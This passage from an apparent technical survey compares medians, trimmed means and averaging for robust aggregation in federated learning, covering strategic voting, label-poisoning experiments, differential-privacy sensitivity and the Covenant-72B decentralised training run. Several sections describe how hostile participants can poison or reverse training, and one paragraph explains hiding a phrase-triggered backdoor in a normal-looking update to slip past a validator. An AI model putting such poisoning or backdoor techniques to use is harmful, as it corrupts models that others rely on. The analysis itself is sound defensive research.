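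Suppose equal groups of voters are at (10, 0), (−10, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). With the ordinary geometric median, Λ is 10 and a voter can gain by a factor of up to 1.74. If the server multiplies the first coordinate by 0.464 before taking the median, the resistance becomes equal in both directions, and the gain disappears as the number of voters grows.

Rescaling the axes doesn't help with the thin rectangle, because each corner still resists vertical movement 100 times as strongly as horizontal movement. El-Mhamdi and colleagues leave open when a suitable transformation exists in general and how to compute it. The right transformation also depends on how much a voter cares about each dimension, so one that suits some voters may give others a reason to lie.

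### What voters want and what they know

These results assume that voters care only about the distance between the outcome and their target. They also allow for a voter who knows all the other reports. For the geometric median, finding the best lie can take a lot of information and computation, and that effort may outweigh what the voter gains by lying.

The median on a line can also reward lying if preferences aren't single-peaked. Suppose a voter likes −1 best, 1 almost as much and 0 least. If the other two votes are 0 and 1, an honest vote gives 0, while a vote of 1 gives 1. But if the other two votes are −1 and 0, the same lie gives 0 instead of −1. The voter therefore needs to know something about the other votes to lie safely. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) compares rules that are all strategyproof under single-peaked preferences by how much of this information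 a voter needs.

Strategyproof methods, which never reward lying, can perform very poorly when people's preferences are unrestricted. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study systems that learn from people's comparisons of their outputs. A single person can nearly ruin the result of one existing method by overstating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. But with ten people, any strategyproof method can achieve as little as a tenth of the best possible average benefit, because it must either always follow one person or choose between two fixed options. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the system can vary each feature independently and using a median of the preferences estimated from each person's answers. This leaves only a small incentive to lie when everyone provides enough data.

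In training, participants care about the final model rather than each round's vector. Chakarov and colleagues tested training with three participants, one of whom scaled up its gradients. The scaling had a smaller effect with the coordinate-wise median than with averaging. They also propose a payment rule, under which participants with longer updates than the others pay those with shorter ones. This removed the incentive to exaggerate with both the median and averaging, but an honest participant with unusual data might also have to pay.

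People don't always lie when lying would benefit them, or tell the truth when lying gains nothing. In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems. A Laboratory Experiment* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021), 120 people voted in groups of five on how to divide 100 units of money among three projects. Under the mean, people tended to vote for extremes when the best strategy was easy to see. The median rule took the median for each project and rescaled the three figures to add up to 100.

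That rescaling can reward lying. In one set-up, honest votes gave medians of 10, 10 and 60, which became 12.5, 12.5 and 75 after rescaling. A participant who wanted 20, 20 and 60 could have got exactly that by voting for 35, 35 and 30, but nobody managed to exploit this.

Honest votes were more common under the median rule than under the mean. Even so, only 13.5% of the median rule's results matched what fully honest voting would have produced, and none of the mean's did. In some set-ups, nobody could gain by lying if the others were honest, but many people still misreported in ways that didn't change their own result. A strategyproof rule allows this because it ensures only that nobody does better by lying than by voting honestly, and a lie that has no effect does equally well.

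## When is averaging still the better choice?

Using a median has a downside for the server in every round, even when no one attacks. If the participants can do only limited harm, that downside can outweigh the benefit.

### How much accuracy a median loses to noise

Averaging is more precise than taking the median when every participant is honest and the errors are normal. If 100 such participants each submit a value with an error of standard deviation 1, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.1. The median's error depends on how many values fall above the true value, which is 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 5. There are about 40 values per unit of distance near the centre, so if 55 values lie above the true value, the median is too high by about 5/40 = 0.125. The median's variance is therefore about (0.125/0.1)² ≈ 1.56 times the average's. In large samples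 the ratio approaches π/2 ≈ 1.57, so a median needs about 157 participants to match the precision of an average of 100.

The coordinate-wise median has this loss in every coordinate, so its total squared error is also 57% higher, however large the model is. The geometric median does better as the number of coordinates d grows. Suppose the errors are independent and equally large in all d coordinates, and let r be the length of one participant's error. Each update pulls with a force of one, so its pull in any one coordinate has a variance of 1/d. If the candidate moves a small distance t from the true value, the average pull back is t × (1 − 1/d) × E(1/r), where E means the expected value. The median settles where this resistance balances the random pulls, which makes its variance in each coordinate

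(1/n) × (1/d) / [(1 − 1/d) × E(1/r)]²

The average's variance is 1/n. The table shows how much higher each median's variance is.

| Coordinates | Coordinate-wise median | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 57% |
| 2 | 57% | 27% |
| 3 | 57% | 18% |
| 10 | 57% | 5% |
| 100 | 57% | 0.5% |

With many coordinates, all the honest updates lie at nearly the same distance from the centre. The geometric median weights each update by one over its distance, so the weights are nearly equal and the result is almost a plain average. This holds only if the noise is spread over many directions. If nearly all of it lies along one line, the median's variance is again 57% higher than the average's.

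### When the noise is uneven

The average has this advantage only when the errors are normally distributed with the same spread for everyone. Hampel (1973) reports in *Robust Estimation* that 5 to 10% wrong values in a data set seem to be the rule. He describes a test by the statistician John Tukey in which a tenth of the values have three times the usual standard deviation. The average's efficiency then drops to about 70%, so it needs about 1.4 times as much data as the best possible method. Hampel rates the median as better in this case, but a direct calculation gives both a variance of about 1.80/n. A trimmed mean that drops 6% of the values at each end keeps its efficiency above about 95% when up to a tenth of the values are noisy.

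In high dimensions, the geometric median gains more from the same change. Suppose a tenth of the participants have three times the usual noise in every coordinate, perhaps because they computed their gradients from a ninth as much data. Their updates lie three times as far from the center, so the geometric median gives them a third of the usual weight. Its variance is then about 1.15/n in each coordinate, compared with 1.80/n for the average. Weighting the average by data size would do slightly better, at 1.10/n, but the server would have to trust the data sizes that participants report.

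So noise alone is a good reason to avoid the coordinate-wise median, but not to avoid the geometric median in a large model.

Hampel also describes a case where robust methods don't apply. If the members of a population differ a lot and the goal is to estimate their expected value, the estimate should include the extreme values. His example is income. If five people earn 20, 20, 30, 40 and 390, a flat tax raises money in proportion to the mean of 100, and the median of 30 doesn't predict the revenue. Training is often like this, because the gradient of the average loss is the mean of the participants' gradients, and medians can be far from that mean when honest data are uneven.

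### Participants who can only mislabel their data

Some attackers can corrupt their data but not the software that computes the updates. For example, users of a large organisation's email system could mark spam as legitimate to weaken a shared spam filter. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) analyse this case in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*. They assume that hostile participants may change any number of labels but otherwise follow the protocol exactly.

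The analysis uses two distances, ξ and A. ξ is the largest distance between any honest participant's true gradient and the honest mean gradient, so it measures heterogeneity. A is the largest distance between a mislabelling participant's gradient and the same mean. The proof for averaging assumes that A is finite, the loss has a lower bound, its gradient changes smoothly, and the sampling noise has limited variance. The proof for robust rules assumes a limit on ξ instead of A.

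The effect of mislabelling on the average takes one line to work out. If a share δ of the participants mislabel their data, then

average of all = honest mean + δ × (mislabelled mean − honest mean)

so the error is at most δA. A robust rule's error is at most ρξ, where ρ is a coefficient like κ but measured against the largest honest distance instead of the variance. Peng and colleagues prove that no rule can have a ρ below δ/(1 − 2δ) when less than a third of the participants are hostile. With one hostile participant in ten, the average's error is at most 0.1A, and no robust rule can guarantee less than 0.125ξ. The average therefore has the better guarantee whenever A is below 1.25ξ.

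After long training, the squared length of the remaining gradient is of order δ²A² for averaging. The paper also proves that no method whose result is independent of who is honest can do better than order δ² × min(A², ξ²). So when A is no larger than about ξ, averaging is order-optimal, meaning that its error is within a constant factor of the best possible. In the paper's comparison, the trimmed mean's error is of order δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)², which is the same order when δ is small but grows without limit as δ approaches one half. The paper doesn't analyse or test either median, although the lower limit on ρ applies to them too.

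### Why a wrong label does limited harm

It isn't obvious that A should be similar to ξ. Peng and colleagues prove it for softmax regression, a simple classifier that gives each class a score and turns the scores into probabilities. For an image with pixel values a, the part of the gradient that belongs to class k is

a × (predicted probability of k − 1) if the label is k, and a × (predicted probability of k) otherwise

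The factor in brackets is between −1 and 1 for any label, so a wrong label can't make the gradient longer than twice the length of a, though it can still point the gradient in a harmful direction.

When each honest participant holds one class that nobody else has, ξ also grows in proportion to the length of the images. With nine honest participants, ten classes and images of similar size everywhere, A is provably at most about eight times ξ. This bound is too loose to show that A is below 1.25ξ, but Peng and colleagues measured both distances during training and found them close to each other.

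The result no longer applies if a participant can send any vector. For example, a participant could compute a gradient from mislabelled data and multiply it by a million before sending it, which would make A, and the possible error of the average, about a million times larger. Relying on this result to justify averaging therefore means trusting every participant's software to send the gradient unaltered.

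### What the mislabelling experiments show

The main experiments used ten workers, one of which had wrong labels. In one attack, that worker changed each label b to 9 − b. In another, it used the label to which the current model gave the lowest probability. The experiments compared averaging with the trimmed mean, centred clipping, FABA, which repeatedly discards the update furthest from the average, and LFighter, a defence designed for mislabelling. LFighter groups similar gradients and discards the smaller, denser group.

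The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of a small neural network on handwritten digits under the first attack. The parameter β sets how evenly the digits are spread across the workers. When β is 5, the workers hold fairly similar mixtures, and when it is 0.01, most of them hold very few different digits.

| β and share of labels changed | Average | Trimmed mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter |
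|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, all | 94.2 | 93.7 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 |
| 0.1, all | 83.3 | 80.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 |
| 0.03, all | 83.1 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 74.4 | 94.0 |
| 0.01, none | 94.6 | 80.1 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
| 0.01, all | 85.1 | 72.6 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 |

Averaging performed best at β = 0.01, as the theory predicts, but with moderately different data it trailed the best rule by about 11 points.

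In the two rows for β = 0.01, averaging lost 9.5 points when all of the worker's labels were changed, while the trimmed mean lost only 7.5. Averaging still finished well ahead because it started 14.5 points higher, with no wrong labels. Its advantage in this test came from handling varied honest data better, not from resisting the attack better, although the paper's title calls the mean "more robust".

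In the most extreme set-up, each of the ten workers held all the images of one class. The mislabelling worker had the only examples of its class, so the model could not learn that class properly under any rule. Every rule did worse than averaging without an attack, but averaging came closest, both on the digits and on CIFAR-10. It generally still did best with two or three mislabelling workers.

### Very small hostile shares

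The idea that averaging might be good enough in practice predates this proof. *Back to the Drawing Board*, a 2022 paper by Shejwalkar and colleagues, critically examined attacks on production federated learning, meaning systems in commercial use. Peng and colleagues say it similarly found averaging robust to poisoning, but note that it offered no theory and considered very small hostile shares, such as fewer than 0.1% of participants.

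At that share, the bound δA is only a thousandth of A. But a large system usually picks a small sample of devices for each round, so the hostile share in a particular round can be higher. If 0.1% of all devices are hostile and the server picks 100 at random, about one round in ten includes at least one hostile device, for a hostile share of at least 1%. Such a round does little damage if hostile updates are about as long as honest ones, but a single one is enough to ruin the model if their length has no limit.

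On uneven data, a median is hardest to justify when only a small share of the updates is hostile, because its error doesn't shrink to zero as the attackers disappear. Averaging is the more sensible choice in that case if the server can limit the length of the updates.

### What clipping does for an average

A server can impose that limit itself by clipping every update to a length C. The honest mean is then no longer than C either, so no hostile update can be more than 2C away from it. This makes A at most 2C, even for participants who ignore the protocol, and the average moves by at most 2δC. (Clipping can also distort the honest mean if many honest updates are longer than C.)

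Whether that is good enough depends on how well the honest updates agree. Let m be the length of the honest mean after clipping. If the hostile participants all send vectors of length C in the opposite direction, they reverse the average when δC > (1 − δ)m. With 1% hostile participants, this requires m to be below C/99. With 25%, m only has to be below C/3, which is quite likely when the honest updates are noisy and mostly cancel.

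### One participant's effect on the result

Clipping also limits how far the average can move when one honest participant's update changes. Replacing v with v′ changes the average of n updates by (v′ − v)/n. Since neither vector is longer than C, the average moves by at most 2C/n, or 0.002C with 1,000 participants.

A median can jump much further. Suppose 501 participants send a vector of length C and the other 500 send its exact opposite. Both medians equal the vector that the 501 sent. If one of the 501 sends the opposite vector instead, both medians flip to it, moving by 2C. Adding more participants doesn't help as long as they are this evenly split.

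A rule's sensitivity is the largest distance its result can move when one input changes. In *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026) give a sensitivity of 2C for the geometric median and Krum, and 2C/(n − 2f) for the trimmed mean. In the trimmed mean, one value can change a coordinate only through the average of the n − 2f values left after trimming.

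The listed bound on how far the coordinate-wise median can jump is 2C√d, or 2,000C with a million coordinates. That is far too pessimistic if the server clips every update to length C. In each coordinate, at least half of the updates lie at least as far from zero as the median does. Summing the squares over all coordinates shows that the median's squared length is at most twice the average squared length of the updates, and so at most 2C². The median is therefore never longer than about 1.41C, so it can't jump by more than about 2.83C.

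### Why sensitivity matters for privacy

A trained model can reveal information about the data behind it. Differential privacy limits this by requiring that the published results would have been almost as likely if one participant's data had been different. Formally, take two collections of data that differ only in one participant's entire data set. For every set of possible outcomes Q,

P(outcome in Q with the first collection) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome in Q with the second) + p

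where p is a very small allowance, such as 0.0001. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 1, no outcome can be more than about 2.7 times as likely under one collection as under the other, apart from that allowance.

The usual method is to add normally distributed noise to the result in every round, with enough noise to hide any one participant's effect. The standard deviation therefore has to be proportional to the sensitivity. It also has to grow with the number of rounds T, because each round reveals a little more. Xiang and colleagues show that this amount is sufficient in each coordinate:

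(2 × sensitivity / ε) × √(2T × ln(1/p))

For 800 rounds, p = 0.0001 and ε = 10, a fairly weak guarantee, the noise is about 24 times the sensitivity. If C = 1 and n = 1,000, the average needs noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05 per coordinate, while the geometric median needs about 49. No update is longer than 1, so that much noise would drown out the median.

Replacing one participant usually moves a median very little, because the honest updates rarely split into two equal groups. But differential privacy has to hold for every possible collection of data, so the noise has to be large enough for the rare case where they do.

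Xiang and colleagues tested this with 1,000 clients, 250 of them hostile, on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Each client had images from only two classes. The server mixed each update with the previous round's result, which already contained noise, and this reduced the sensitivity of every rule by the same factor. On the digits, without privacy noise, the geometric median beat the trimmed mean under three of the four attacks. With privacy noise, only the trimmed mean and centred clipping reached meaningful accuracy among the rules they tried in this system, and the trimmed mean did best. The noise therefore seems to have made the geometric median fail.

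The overestimated sensitivity may have made the coordinate-wise median look worse than it should have, but correcting it wouldn't have made the median competitive with averaging. Even the corrected sensitivity, 2.83C, is about 1,400 times the average's in a group of this size.

The experiments include the plain average only as a baseline with no hostile clients, so they don't support using it under attack. With 250 hostile clients out of 1,000, the trimmed mean's sensitivity is 0.004C, only twice the average's, and it also discards extreme values. The trimmed mean is therefore a better choice than the plain average or a median for a server that needs both privacy and robustness.

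The counting protocol described earlier avoids this problem by adding its noise to the counts, because one participant can change a count by at most one, however far the median might move.

### Covenant-72B: an average with limits on each input

The open *Covenant-72B* run shows that averaging can work at a large scale. It trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At least 70 different participants contributed over the whole run, and each was expected to have at least eight high-end graphics processors. A validator checked their updates and accepted at most 20 per round. On average, about 24 participants were active at a time, and about 17 had their updates included.

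Before averaging, the run scaled the contributions relative to their median length. A median works well here because each length is a single number, so errors can't build up over billions of coordinates. A few colluders also can't shift the median very far if the honest lengths are similar.

Suppose that after scaling no contribution is longer than the median length L. One participant out of 17 can then move the average by at most 2L/17, or about 0.12L. Enough colluding participants could still reverse the average. This would take six of the 17 if the honest updates agree well enough that their mean has length 0.5L, or three if they agree less and their mean has length 0.2L.

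Hostile participants would first have to pass the validator's loss tests, which an update that reverses training would normally fail. The validator can test only some participants each round, so Lidin and colleagues also had it keep a long-term ranking, to avoid including or excluding anyone because of one lucky or unlucky batch. Faster checks on all participants caught those who had stopped responding or were out of sync with the current model.

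Averaging also suited the way the run compressed its updates. Each participant sent only the 64 largest values from every block of 4,096 and saved the rest to add to later updates. The unsent values counted as zero. With 17 contributors, a coordinate-wise median would be zero wherever fewer than nine of them had sent a value for the same parameter. Unless their choices overlapped heavily, the median would discard most of the update, while an average includes every value sent.

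These measures guard well against faulty machines, oversized updates and participants who copy others or do no work. They are weaker against someone who trains honestly for most tasks but hides something extra in the update, such as a backdoor that makes the model misbehave only when a particular phrase appears. Such an update can have a normal length and reduce the loss on ordinary text. A participant could also build up a good ranking before attacking. The published results cover benchmarks, communication speed and participation but include no trial with deliberate attackers, so how much the checks would catch is unknown.

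The approach also depends on every participant working on the whole model, as they did in this run, so that there are complete updates to compare and average. If participants hold different layers instead, they pass intermediate results to each other, and neither a mean nor a median of updates can check those results. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) places trusted machines between the layers to look for unusual values.

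The *Covenant-72B* participants also trained on public web text that the organisers had prepared and divided up. This probably kept the honest updates fairly similar, and it made the validator's tests possible. A server that coordinates hospitals can't run such tests because it doesn't have the patient records.
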